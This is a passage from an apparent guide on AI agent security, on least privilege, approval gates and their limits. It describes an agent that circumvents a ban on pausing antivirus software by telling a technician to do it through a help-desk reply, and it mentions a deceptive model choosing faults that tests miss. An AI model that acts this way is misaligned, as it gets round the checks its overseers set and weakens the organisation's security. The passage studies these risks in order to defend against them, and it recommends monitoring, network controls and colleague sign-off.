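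Limiting an agent's permissions helps even when nobody understands the action it proposes. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it works without a user, from its agency, which depends partly on the tools it has. An agent that can only run calculations may work unsupervised all night and do little harm. Least privilege restricts what an agent can do at all, while an approval gate restricts only what it may do without a person's approval.

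These measures have limits too. Testing on last month's data won't reveal a fault that affects only leap years, and a deceptive model could choose a fault that the test is unlikely to find. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, since it can't improve the pension software without access to it. If neither a person nor a test can establish that a change is safe enough, the department should refuse it, even though this means refusing some good changes.

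### Harm through actions nobody listed

Researchers also doubt that a list of gated and banned actions can stop a capable agent from finding ways around it. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from taking an action but allowed to send email, so it emails a person and persuades them to take the action.

This could easily happen on the help desk. The department has banned its agent from pausing antivirus software but lets it answer staff tickets without approval. A technician files a ticket about an installation that keeps failing. The agent replies, "Pause the antivirus on L-2093 and try again," and he does. The gateway has worked as designed, and the logs contain only a ticket reply and a technician's ordinary change. The agent need not have meant any harm, because pausing the antivirus may have been the quickest way to finish the job.

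The Model Spec's rule against indirectly getting around restrictions applies to this case. A trained habit has an advantage over an approval gate because the harmful reply uses the same tool as hundreds of helpful ones. The department could require approval for every reply, but its approvers would soon have too many to read.

The security response is again to add other layers. Shavit and colleagues, although they write mainly about AI safety, recommend network controls that confine an agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring for differences between what agents say they intend and what they do, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The department can also require a technician to get a colleague's agreement before pausing the antivirus software, so that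 the agent's message achieves much less, whoever receives it.

Permission limits are the strongest part of this response, because the department only has to decide what the agent can reach, not foresee every harmful action. But a help-desk agent has to message staff, and staff who trust its messages can act on them using their own permissions. The department should therefore label the agent's messages clearly and tell technicians that advice from the agent doesn't authorise a change.
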